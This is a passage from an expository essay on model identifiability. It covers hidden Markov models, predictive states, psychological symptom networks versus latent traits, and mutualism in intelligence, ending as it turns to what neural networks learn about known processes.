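With d = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the covariances at lags one and two are 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128 and 0.16 × 0.64 = 0.1024. Within this symmetric family, these two figures are enough to recover both p and d, except for which coin we call the first. Their ratio is 0.8, so p = 0.9, and 0.128 / 0.8 = 0.16, so d = 0.4.

The covariance at lag one alone would not have been enough. If one coin always lands heads, the other always lands tails, and the person keeps the coin 75.6% of the time, the covariance at lag one is still 0.25 × 0.512 = 0.128, so pairs of neighbouring tosses have the same probabilities as before. But the covariance at lag two is about 0.066 instead of 0.1024, and the probability of three heads in a row is 28.6% instead of 30.4%.

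### What the identifiability theorems guarantee

Similar results hold for many models besides the one with two symmetric coins. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that under three conditions the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines all the transition and output probabilities, apart from the labels of the states. The modeller must know the number of states. The transition matrix, the table of the numbers Aᵢⱼ, must have full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The output distributions must be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

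The redrawn coins violate the second condition. Both rows of their transition matrix are (0.5, 0.5), so the current coin carries no information about the next. When the person keeps the coin 90% of the time, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the condition holds. With two states, the third condition requires only that the coins differ, but with three that isn't enough. Coins that land heads 90%, 50% and 10% of the time all differ, but they fail the condition because the middle one is the average of the other two. No three coins can satisfy it, because each coin has only two possible outcomes.

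Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, covered such cases with a weaker guarantee. They proved that the parameters are almost always identifiable, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. Ted Petrie had proved a version of this in 1969. The required number of consecutive observations depends on the number of states and possible outputs. Two states with two outputs need three observations. Ten states need 19 if there are two possible outputs, but only five if there are four, as with the letters of DNA.

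Both proofs use the fact that, once we know the hidden state at one moment, the earlier observations, the present one and the later ones are independent of each other. The data therefore form a three-way table with a hidden variable behind it, and a theorem by Joseph Kruskal shows when only one set of probabilities can produce such a table. The theorem has no equivalent for two-way tables, which is why pairs of tosses could not distinguish the two sets of coins above.

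A guarantee about unlimited data may not help with a finite sample. If the person keeps the coin 51% of the time instead of 50%, the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues applies, but the covariance at lag two is only 0.000064. The listener would need roughly 15 million tosses to make the standard error of this covariance as small as the covariance.

The theorems also assume that a hidden Markov model with the stated number of states produced the data. Suppose that the screen hides a computer with no coins. It stores a number, initially 50%, which it uses as the belief in the first coin. It calls out a head with the corresponding probability, then updates the number by the rule above. Its calls have the same probabilities as the tosses of the two coins. A listener who assumed two states would recover coins of 90% and 10% and a 90% chance of keeping the coin, as precisely as they liked, but would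 be wrong about what was behind the screen. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the computer's stored number can take infinitely many values rather than two.

Knowing the number of states matters for a similar reason. Someone who allowed three coins could replace the first with two identical 90% coins and split the transition probabilities between them. The model would have an extra coin but predict the same data.

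### How hard it is to check a particular model

Two given models are easy to compare. If they have n and m states and differ at all in the probabilities of their outputs, they differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 observations. For two models with two coins each, it is enough to compare the probabilities of sequences of up to three tosses. Large models have too many such sequences to list, but an algorithm based on the update rule can compare the models without listing them. It takes polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

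Finding out whether any rival exists is harder. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, studied the problem of deciding whether any model in a given range of alternatives has the same output probabilities as a given model. They showed that all the usual versions of this problem are in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially in the size of the input. An algorithm that always gives the right answer therefore exists.

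They also proved that the problem is coNP-hard if the modeller may fix some of the probabilities in advance. This means it is at least as hard as establishing that a logical formula is false for every assignment of truth values to its variables. Their proof turns a formula into a hidden Markov model whose output probabilities encode the truth values. The model has a rival exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a method for deciding identifiability would also decide whether the formula can be true. The problem remains coNP-hard when there are only two possible outputs.

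Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-hard problem, and one exists only if P = NP. The result does not show that the running time must grow exponentially. It also concerns the worst case, so particular models may be easy to check. Zubia and Jansen leave open how hard the problem is for two weaker kinds of identifiability: whether a model can be distinguished from all others sufficiently close to it, and whether almost all the models in a family are identifiable.

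### Speech recognition without a vocal tract

For decades, speech recognition was the best-known use of hidden Markov models. A recogniser divides the audio into short frames, often one every hundredth of a second. It typically gives each speech sound three states, for its beginning, middle and end, and looks for the words whose chain of states makes the frames most probable. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) reports that engineers first used the method more than 35 years earlier, and that it was still the consensus choice for commercial products and research.

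The same paper points out that everyone had always known the model's independence assumptions were false. The model assumes that frames from one state are independent of each other, like repeated tosses of one coin. But a speaker's tongue and jaw move smoothly, so each frame closely resembles the last. Some researchers built models with a physical counterpart. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)(Invited Talk)* (2013) cites one with hidden articulators (the movable parts of the mouth) and another with the hidden resonances of the vocal tract. Ordinary hidden Markov models nevertheless remained the standard.

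A false assumption can do little harm to recognition and still spoil a measurement, as the coins show. Suppose an assistant writes down every toss three times, and the listener treats the copies as separate tosses of one coin. After a single head, the listener should be 90% sure that it came from the first coin, but instead calculates 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 99.9%. The first coin is still the more probable one, so the listener identifies the coin correctly as often as before, but the stated confidence is wrong. A recogniser that counts ten similar frames as ten separate pieces of evidence may likewise choose the right word with far too much confidence.

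### Better fit and worse grammar

In speech recognition, engineers decide in advance which states belong to which sound. A stricter test is to fit a model without assigning meanings to its states, then check whether the states match categories people already use. Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn’t EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, did this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. He fitted hidden Markov models to a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, treating each word as one output, and compared the states with the tags that human annotators had given the same words.

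To make the comparison, Johnson paired states with tags in two ways. In one-to-one matching, each tag can have at most one state. In many-to-one matching, each state gets the tag it most often coincides with, so several states can share a tag. If a model divides the nouns between two states, many-to-one matching counts both as correct, while one-to-one matching counts only one.

| Model | One-to-one accuracy | Many-to-one accuracy |
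|---|---|---|
| 50 states, fitted by EM | 40% | 62% |
| 25 states, fitted by EM | 46% | 56% |
| 50 states, with a prior that favours uneven use of the states | 47% | 50% |

Johnson attributes the low figure of 40% to EM distributing words among states much more evenly than they are distributed among tags. Six tags cover more than 55% of the words. Using fewer states, or a prior that favours uneven use, made the distribution more like that of the tags and improved the one-to-one score.

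These results suggest that likelihood is a poor guide to grammar. A model with 50 states can reproduce any model with 25, so its best possible likelihood is at least as high, but its one-to-one accuracy was lower. Its many-to-one accuracy was higher, however, and Johnson did not tabulate likelihood against accuracy. Within a single run, accuracy often fell after the first few rounds, but after about 100 rounds it rose along with the likelihood.

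Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, provides more direct evidence. He started with probabilities counted from hand-tagged text, deliberately degraded them in some tests, and then ran the Baum–Welch algorithm on untagged text. Each round either raised the likelihood of that text or left it unchanged. But in the 12 of his 24 tests where he had left the word probabilities intact, tagging accuracy peaked within the first three rounds and then declined. In the other 12, accuracy generally rose, but from a much lower level. Elworthy concludes that the algorithm approaches an optimum for the model that is not the optimum by linguists' standards. In preliminary experiments, he also found that perplexity, his measure of how far the model had converged, did not correlate strongly with accuracy.

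The starting point therefore matters a great deal. In another of Elworthy's experiments, the initial model had neither useful word probabilities nor useful transitions. Its best accuracy on ambiguous words was between 56% and 81%, depending on the text, whereas choosing each word's most frequent tag gave 85–89%. *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)* (Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad, 2008) answered Johnson, with the qualification given in its title. If the states match the parts of speech only after a good start, much of the match is due to the linguistic knowledge that went into the start.

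The tags may be partly a convention. The two collections of text that Elworthy used have 134 and 48 different tags, so linguists do not agree on a true number of states. A state that covers only the names of companies may be a good category even though it matches no tag. This weakens the case that Johnson's models were wrong about English, but it also means that good fit does not show what their states stand for.

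### States that somebody can check

Some hidden states have a meaning that people can test without the model. Gene-finding programs label each letter of a DNA sequence with a state such as "protein-coding" or "between genes". Biologists can check these labels by sequencing the RNA a cell makes and seeing which stretches of DNA it matches. They can also set the model's probabilities from known genes, so each state has a meaning before anyone applies the model to a new sequence. Gassiat and colleagues describe a related use, in which the data are counts of RNA fragments along the genome and the states are levels of transcription (how actively the cell copies each stretch of DNA into RNA).

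Ion channels are pores in the cell membrane that let charged particles through when open. A researcher records the current through a channel and fits a model in which some hidden states stand for an open channel and others for a closed one. The difference between open and closed is physically real, and structural biologists have imaged channels in both conditions. But the model may have several closed states, and the current does not distinguish them directly because none of them conducts.

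Statisticians call states with the same output distribution aliased. Weiss and Nadler (2018), in *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States*, worked out when models with exactly two such states are identifiable. If all the transition probabilities are positive, they never are, and each model has infinitely many equivalents. The following two models of a channel, for example, give the same probability to every possible record of open and closed periods:

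| | To open | To closed 1 | To closed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1**: from open | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| from closed 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| from closed 2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| **Model 2**: from open | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| from closed 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| from closed 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

In both models, an open channel has an 11% chance of closing for exactly one step, a 6.7% chance of closing for two and a 4.3% chance of closing for three. But the channel reopens from the second closed state 10% of the time in model 1 and 30% of the time in model 2. A biologist who read either reopening figure as a property of the protein could be wrong by a factor of three, even with unlimited recordings of this kind.

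This is compatible with the theorem of Allman and colleagues, because models with aliased states are among its exceptions. Picking output probabilities at random would never give two states exactly the same ones, but two closed states of an ion channel have the same output because neither conducts. A guarantee for almost all models is therefore of little use to researchers who study systems like this.

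### Models that keep only the predictions

The two channel models are equivalent because the second closed state of model 2 behaves like an equal mixture of the two closed states of model 1. For example, such a mixture reopens with probability (50% + 10%) / 2 = 30%. *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (Hayashi, 2018) gives a general criterion for equivalence, part of which comes from earlier work by Ito, Amari and Kobayashi. Two beliefs about the hidden state count as the same if they lead to the same predictions for all future outputs. Two models are then equivalent if and only if an invertible linear map turns the distinct beliefs of one into those of the other and preserves how they change with each observation.

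If only the predictions matter, the modeller can leave out the hidden states altogether. A predictive state representation, an approach that researchers in machine learning introduced in the early 2000s, describes the condition of a system by the probabilities of certain future observations. For the two coins with a 90% chance of keeping the coin, one number is enough, the probability q that the next toss is a head. It starts at 0.5 and changes as follows:

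after a head, q becomes 0.9 − 0.072/q;
after a tail, q becomes 0.1 + 0.072/(1 − q).

After one head, the rule gives 0.9 − 0.144 = 75.6%, and after a second head it gives 80.5%, as in the table of beliefs. It makes the same predictions as the hidden Markov model without any reference to coins.

A modeller can also estimate the two constants directly from the tosses. The rule for heads implies that the next two tosses are both heads with probability 0.9q − 0.072, which a modeller who doesn't know the constants can write as αq + β. At the start, q is 0.5 and two heads have a probability of 0.378, so 0.5α + β = 0.378. After one head, q is 0.756. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.3042, so the probability of two more heads after the first is 0.3042 / 0.5 = 0.6084, and 0.756α + β = 0.6084. Solving the two equations gives α = 0.9 and β = −0.072. The rule for tails follows by symmetry.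 The listener can estimate all these probabilities by counting, so there is no need to guess starting values or worry about local maxima.

This approach also removes the differences that no observation could reveal. For all three sets of redrawn coins, q is always 0.5, so they have the same predictive model. The two models of the ion channel also share a single predictive model.

Computational mechanics, which physicists began to develop in the 1980s, starts from the same idea. Two past sequences belong to the same class, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. A machine that never produces two tails in a row and otherwise behaves like a fair coin has two causal states, because all that matters about its past is whether the last result was a tail. A system's causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the smallest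 model that predicts as well as the whole past does and whose current state an observer can work out from that past.

The number of causal states need not match the number of parts in the mechanism. The redrawn coins have one causal state, although there may be two coins. When the person keeps the coin 90% of the time, there are still two coins but infinitely many causal states. Each further head in an unbroken run raises q towards a limit of about 81.1% that it never reaches, so runs of different lengths belong to different causal states. A neural network trained to predict the tosses would have to keep track of q in some form, whether or not it represented the coins.

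Despite their name, causal states do not show what an intervention would do. To predict what happens if someone makes the person keep one coin, we need to know that there are coins. The computer with its stored number follows the same rule for q and has the same causal states, but it has no coins.

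## Network analysis: interacting parts or a common cause

Network analysis, like a predictive state representation, can describe data without hidden states, by linking the observed variables directly. Many psychologists use it because they doubt that a hidden cause such as "depression" or "general intelligence" produces the symptoms and test scores they record. But a network of symptoms that influence one another can give exactly the same probabilities for the observed data as a hidden trait that influences them all.

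### From correlations to links

In such a network, each variable is a node. The simplest method links every pair of variables that correlate, but this also links pairs that are related only through other variables. Suppose that sleep problems and fatigue have a correlation of 0.6, fatigue and poor concentration 0.5, and sleep problems and poor concentration 0.3. Psychologists usually prefer partial correlations, which measure how far two variables are still related after accounting for the others. For three variables a, b and c, the partial correlation of a and b is

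(r_ab − r_ac · r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

For sleep problems and poor concentration, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so the network has no link between them. Once we know how tired someone is, also knowing how they sleep doesn't help us predict their concentration.

Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, point out that this chain does not show which symptom causes which. The same chain would appear if the causes ran from the first symptom to the last, from the last to the first, or from the middle symptom to the other two. A hidden common cause of all the symptoms would leave every pair linked, because no symptom measures that cause perfectly. For example, if a trait has a correlation of 0.7 with each symptom, each pair of symptoms has a correlation of 0.49 and, after controlling for the third, a partial correlation of (0.49 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) =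 0.33.

Borsboom, Deserno and colleagues (2021) explain in *Network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science* that only one network of partial correlations gives a particular set of probabilities, whereas different Bayesian network diagrams can give the same set. But direct effects, feedback loops and unrecorded common causes can all produce the same network of partial correlations, so even unlimited data would identify only the links, not what causes them.

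For yes-or-no items, researchers often use the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Each item xᵢ is +1 (yes) or −1 (no), and a pattern of answers has the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where exp(a) means eᵃ and the second sum covers each pair once. The number τᵢ is the item's own tendency towards yes, ωᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between two items, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z for 20 items means adding up more than a million patterns. Researchers can avoid this by using logistic regression to predict each item from all the others. This gives two estimates of each link, which they average.

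### Symptoms and abilities that act on one another

A streptococcal infection can cause a fever, a sore throat and white patches in the throat, and killing the bacteria removes all three. Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychiatry adopted this disease model early but has repeatedly failed to find underlying entities that cause the symptoms. In their network theory, a mental disorder is a cluster of symptoms that cause one another. For example, thoughts about contamination cause distress, and the distress leads to handwashing, which temporarily relieves it.

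Intelligence research has a similar dispute. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, trace it to Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively. Spearman later explained this by a single general ability, g, that influences every score. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism model instead, in which abilities help each other to grow. Each ability xᵢ has a limit Kᵢ that depends on genes and environment, and grows at the rate

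dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ),

where aᵢ sets the speed of growth and Mᵢⱼ is the help that ability i gets from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose there are two abilities, and each point of one adds m points to the other. Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁) / (1 − m²). If the limits K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally among children, the correlation between the adult abilities is 2m / (1 + m²). When m = 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, although nothing in the model corresponds to g.

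*Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes Riet van Bork and colleagues, who say that any dataset with only positive correlations will support a general-factor model, whether or not such a factor exists.

### One distribution, three mechanisms

The two readings can be exactly equivalent. Suppose that n items have links of equal weight c and no tendency of their own towards yes or no. Let S be the sum of the answers. Since each xᵢ² is 1, S² equals n plus twice the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. The Ising formula therefore becomes

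P(x) = exp(cS²/2) / Z,

with the constant factor absorbed into Z. The next step uses an identity that Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, credit the mathematician Mark Kac with applying to this problem. For any number a,

exp(a²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2 + at) dt,

where the integral covers all values of t. This holds because −t²/2 + at equals a²/2 − (t − a)²/2, and the area under the standard bell curve is one. Setting a = √c·S gives

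exp(cS²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2) · exp(√c·t·x₁) · … · exp(√c·t·xₙ) dt.

The square of S has gone, and each item now has its own factor. We can turn these factors into probabilities by dividing each by its total for yes and no:

P(xᵢ given t) = exp(√c·t·xᵢ) / (exp(√c·t) + exp(−√c·t)).

To compensate, we multiply the rest of the integrand by the same totals and call the result f(t):

f(t) = (1/Z)(1/√(2π)) exp(−t²/2)(exp(√c·t) + exp(−√c·t))ⁿ.

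The probability of a pattern is now ∫ f(t) · P(x₁ given t) · … · P(xₙ given t) dt. This is the Rasch model, which psychologists use to measure ability from right and wrong answers. It has a hidden trait t, whose distribution in the population is f, and the answers are independent once we know t.

With three items and c = 0.5, S is ±3 if all the answers agree and ±1 otherwise. The exponentials are exp(2.25) = 9.49 and exp(0.25) = 1.28, and Z is 2 × 9.49 + 6 × 1.28 = 26.7. Three yeses therefore have a probability of 9.49 / 26.7 = 0.356, and each pattern with one no has a probability of 0.048.

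To check the trait model separately, we can approximate the integral by using only whole-number values of t:

| Trait level t | Share of people, f(t) | Chance of yes to each item | Share with this level and three yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 94.4% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 98.6% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 99.7% | 2.4% |
| All other levels | 44.2% | | 0.3% |

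The last column adds up to 35.6% before rounding. The same calculation gives 4.8% for each pattern with one no.

The distribution f is not Gaussian, and it has two peaks whenever nc is greater than 1. In this example they lie at about −1.8 and +1.8. A trait with a standard Gaussian distribution and the same item probabilities would produce three yeses only about 23% of the time. With three items, a researcher could make up the difference by assuming a closer relation between trait and answers, but with more items and a large enough sample, the researcher could tell the two distributions apart. The shape of f also depends on n, which would be odd for a real trait, because people's abilities don't depend on how many questions a researcher asks.

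Kruis and Maris show that selection can produce the same data. Suppose that three symptoms are unrelated and that each affects half the population. A study recruits everyone with all three symptoms as patients, everyone with none as healthy volunteers, and only 13.5% of people with one or two. The share of participants with all three symptoms is then 0.125 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.135) = 0.356, and the other patterns match too. Selecting participants this way creates the links between symptoms, just as looking only at people with a fever linked infection to vaccination.

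If the links differ in weight, the equivalent model may need several traits. Epskamp and colleagues describe a chain of three items, where each link between neighbours has a weight of 0.5 and the two ends are not linked. The equivalent model has one trait that raises all three items and another that raises the first and lowers the third. The two traits' contributions to a link between the first and third items cancel.

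*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that equivalent models need not be equally plausible, because a restriction that makes sense in one may have no clear meaning in the other. A missing link is natural in a network, but the trait model here can reproduce it only through an exact cancellation. The paper also proposes a test to distinguish sparse networks, which have few links, from single-factor models. If a single factor raises every score, controlling for the other scores weakens the correlation between any two but never removes or reverses it. The test can therefore count against a single-factor model, but not against models with several hidden traits.

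### Which conclusions depend on the mechanism

A person's sum score is meaningful under either reading. In the trait model, the best estimate of t from a set of answers is √c·S, so people with more yeses always get higher estimates. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* reports that the sum ranks people by the trait, at least approximately, in a wide range of such models. If there is no trait, the sum still measures how many symptoms a person has, but the trait model's margin of error no longer applies. In that model, a person with three yeses has an estimated trait of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation describes uncertainty about a hidden value, which does not exist if the symptoms simply cause one another.

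Predictions from one symptom to another also survive, but the effects of treatment do not. Suppose a treatment removes one of the three symptoms in everybody in the study and does nothing else:

| | Symptoms cause one another | Hidden trait | Selected participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with all three symptoms before treatment | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Chance of the third symptom in someone with the other two | 88% | 88% | 88% |
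| Share with another given symptom before treatment | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share with that symptom after treatment | 19% | 50% | 50% |

The 19% figure assumes that each link works equally strongly in both directions and that the remaining symptoms have had time to settle. Under those assumptions, the other symptoms are as likely after one is removed as they are when it is observed to be absent. If a hidden trait causes the symptoms instead, removing one does not change the others, just as pushing a barometer's needle does not change the weather.

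### Evidence from treatments

Treating insomnia in people who are also depressed comes close to this experiment. *From Better Sleep to Improved Mood* reports that recent meta-analyses found a small to moderate effect on depression from cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. We would expect this if poor sleep causes other symptoms.

But *Does online insomnia treatment reduce depressive symptoms?*, a report of a randomised trial, notes that the therapy also promotes exercise and a regular routine, teaches relaxation and challenges unhelpful thoughts. Therapists use similar techniques against depression itself, so mood might improve even if sleep played no part. The therapy is not an intervention on sleep in Woodward's sense, because it can affect mood by other routes. Trials that test its components separately would help to distinguish these routes.

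Another approach adds the treatment to the network as a node. *Network characteristics of the youth's insomnia and emotional symptoms* cites one such study, in which difficulties with falling and staying asleep improved early and dissatisfaction with sleep improved after four weeks. The study's researchers concluded that the therapy acts on sleep and reaches other symptoms through the network's links. This order fits their conclusion, but a common cause could also affect sleep sooner than mood.

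*Symptom heterogeneity in students with mild to severe depression symptomatology* reports that an online therapy for depression was directly linked to only four of nine symptoms, including fatigue and sleep problems. If the therapy had acted on a single common cause, it should have been directly linked to all nine, because the other symptoms are never a complete measure of the cause. This is evidence for the network reading, although the five missing links may just have been too weak to detect.

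For intelligence, the evidence from interventions looks worse for mutualism. *Looking for transfer in all the wrong places* (2024) reports that cognitive training for older adults has mostly improved only the skills practised. Stine-Morrow, Manavbasi and colleagues object that studies usually test other skills only when a person first encounters a new task, so they would not detect whether training helped people learn the new task faster.

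An online forum post, *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability using evidence*, argues that small brain lesions can damage a specific ability such as working memory without lowering g, which would rule out mutualism. But under mutualism, abilities help each other grow during development, and an injury to an adult brain comes after that. Such an injury is a better test of whether the abilities still depend on each other.

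### Evidence from repeated measurements

A network based on one survey describes differences between people, which may not match what happens within a person. People who exercise a lot tend to have a low resting heart rate, although exercise raises the heart rate while it lasts. Time series can separate the two. Borsboom and colleagues describe a study of 80 students in Leiden who reported their mood and social contacts four times a day for two weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Worry and nervousness were strongly linked within the same three-hour window, but neither predicted the other in the next window. Online contact did predict later difficulty relaxing. Since some unrecorded event could have led to both the contact and the difficulty relaxing, Borsboom and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test in experiments.

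They also tested a prediction about attitudes. If opinions and feelings about a politician reinforce each other, stronger links between them should push people towards the extremes, as a larger c separates the two peaks of f. Americans' overall ratings of Bill Clinton became more spread out between 1992 and 1996, with the variance rising from 653 to 925. The links among their separate opinions and feelings strengthened over the whole period, but weakened between 1993 and 1994, even though the variance also rose then. The network theory explains why strong links and extreme ratings should go together. A trait model can reproduce the pattern, but only by taking the change in the trait's distribution as given.

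In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) made the most direct comparison of theories of intelligence. They tested vocabulary and reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. In their mutualism model, each ability helps the other to grow. In a rival model, based on investment theory, reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. In another, both depend only on g. The mutualism model fitted the data best by a wide margin. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and good reasoners gained more in vocabulary.

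Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* extended the finding to ages 7 to 13.

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, argue that measurement error could produce this pattern. In their example, a professional darts player averages 26 points and a beginner averages 16. If both score 15 in one round, the professional will probably improve more in the next, although neither has become more skilled. Similarly, if two teenagers get the same reasoning score, the one with the larger vocabulary is more likely to have scored below their usual level, and so to do better next time.

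The models of Kievit and colleagues compare people with equal initial scores in this way. In the reanalysis, vocabulary had a standardised effect of 0.203 on the change in reasoning when initial reasoning was held equal. When it was not held equal, the effect was 0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022, where 0.374 is the correlation between the two initial scores and −0.602 is the effect of initial reasoning on the change in reasoning.

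Vocabulary may still have an effect. In the mutualism model, growth slows as an ability approaches its limit, so people who already reason well should gain less. These people also tend to have large vocabularies, so an analysis that ignores initial reasoning could miss a real benefit of vocabulary. The data fit this model, but they also fit noisy tests with no mutual help between abilities. Testing people again within a few days, before their abilities could change much, would show how much of the pattern is noise.

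Testing people more times has not settled whether abilities interact or share a common cause. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) examined a study that had tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that these two abilities reinforce each other. They simulated data with the same correlations, and all five models they tried fitted it very well. One gave a positive effect of learning on later intelligence, two with time reversed implied negative effects, and another showed no effect. The fifth included no direct effects between the abilities.

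### How well the links replicate

The estimated links, which these disputes take for granted, are often uncertain. Forbes, Wright and colleagues, in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms between and within two very similar samples. They concluded that the results were unstable, probably in part because researchers measure individual symptoms with a lot of error. *False alarm?* (2017) reanalysed the comparison and disputed the conclusion.

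*Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics* (2019) then compared networks of depression and anxiety in 403 people at two times, and also compared four networks of post-traumatic stress from an earlier study. Between 39% and 49% of the links in each network failed to replicate, although standard summary statistics suggested that the networks were stable and consistent. Some of these failures would be expected even if the true networks were identical, because sampling error can make a weak link appear in one estimate and not in another. Two networks can also have a high overall correlation and still differ in many links. Neither the replication failure rate nor the overall correlation shows how strongly the data support a particular link.

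*Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (Huth, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 293 networks from 126 papers. For each possible link, it calculates how many times more probable the data are if the link exists than if it doesn't. For a third of the links, the data favoured neither answer by more than a factor of three. For about half, the evidence was weak, favouring one answer by a factor of three to ten. For fewer than 20%, the factor was above ten. The evidence was conclusive for more than half of a network's links only in studies with more than 70 observations per possible link. A network of 20 symptoms has 190 possible links, so reaching that ratio would take over 13,000 people.

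Measures of which symptom is most central can be even less stable. Their stability coefficient is roughly the share of patients that researchers can drop without changing the ranking of symptoms much. In *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy*, it was 0.36 before treatment for social anxiety. After treatment, it was 0.05 for patients who had recovered and 0.00 for those who had not.

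A stable ranking of symptoms by centrality would still be of little use to therapists for choosing which symptoms to treat. Borsboom and colleagues note that centrality is often a poor guide to causal influence. Even a perfectly replicated network could come from a hidden trait that causes the symptoms.

### Growing networks and brain networks

In some networks, people can observe the links, such as hyperlinks between web pages. The mechanism that formed them may still be uncertain, because different processes can produce the same degree distribution (the share of nodes with each number of links). Many researchers have looked for scale-free networks, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k.

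In 1999, the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that such networks grow by preferential attachment, meaning that each new node links to existing nodes with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. If one node arrives per step and makes m links, the network has about mt links after t steps. Each link has two ends, so there are about 2mt link ends, and a node with k links gains new ones at the rate m · k / (2mt) = k / (2t). A node that arrived at step s therefore has about m√(t/s) links, and the share of nodes with more than k links is about (m/k)². With m = 2, about 1% of nodes have more than 20 links.

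A network that never grew can have nearly the same degree distribution. Suppose each node has a fixed popularity, the share of nodes with a popularity above w is (2/w)², and the chance of a link between two nodes is proportional to the product of their popularities. The nodes with the most links are then the most popular ones, not the oldest. Records of when each node joined could distinguish the two processes, but the degree distribution alone could not.

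In brain research, a functional network links regions whose activity correlates over time, while a structural network links regions that nerve fibres connect. If one region drives two others and its activity has a correlation of 0.7 with that of each, the activity of those two can have a correlation of 0.49 even if no fibres connect them. A partial correlation removes this link only if the researchers recorded the driving region. Conversely, two connected regions may show no correlation if the effects of a direct and an indirect pathway cancel out.

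The difference matters for predicting what an injury will do. In *Rethinking the neuropsychology of g*, Bowren studied patients with localised brain damage and related their general ability (g) to the networks the damage affected. Structural networks provided information about g that the location of the damage and its functional network did not, and Bowren concluded that structural networks matter more for g than functional ones.

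## Neural networks trained on processes whose rules are known

The true causes of depression are unknown, so researchers cannot compare a network of symptoms with them. Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test. Researchers can write the rules of a process themselves, train a network to predict what the process produces, and then examine every number the network computes to check whether a network that predicts accurately also represents the rules internally.

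### Why a network need not copy the process, and why it might

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum, z, of the values from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, z), and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations.

Even a single layer of such units can reproduce practically any curve. Three units give the function

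max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3),

which rises from 0 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2, falls back to 0 at x = 3, and is 0 everywhere else. By adding up many of these tents, with different heights and positions, a network can trace any continuous curve over a limited range as closely as we like. Mathematicians proved the first versions of this universal approximation theorem in 1989, and it also holds for functions of many inputs.

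Suppose a network reproduces a month of tides at a harbour with one tent-shaped function for each hour. The heights of the tents are the entries in the tide table, and no number in the network represents the moon. The network cannot predict the following month, because every tent is zero there. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network gives accurate outputs over the chosen range, but not that the network reproduces the process that produces the tides.

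A large network has room for such a table. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, point out that a network with more parameters than its task requires has infinitely many perfectly accurate solutions, most of which need not have any structure people can interpret. But a rule is shorter than a table and also covers cases not in the data. Ratzon and Barak studied when training leads a network to the rule.

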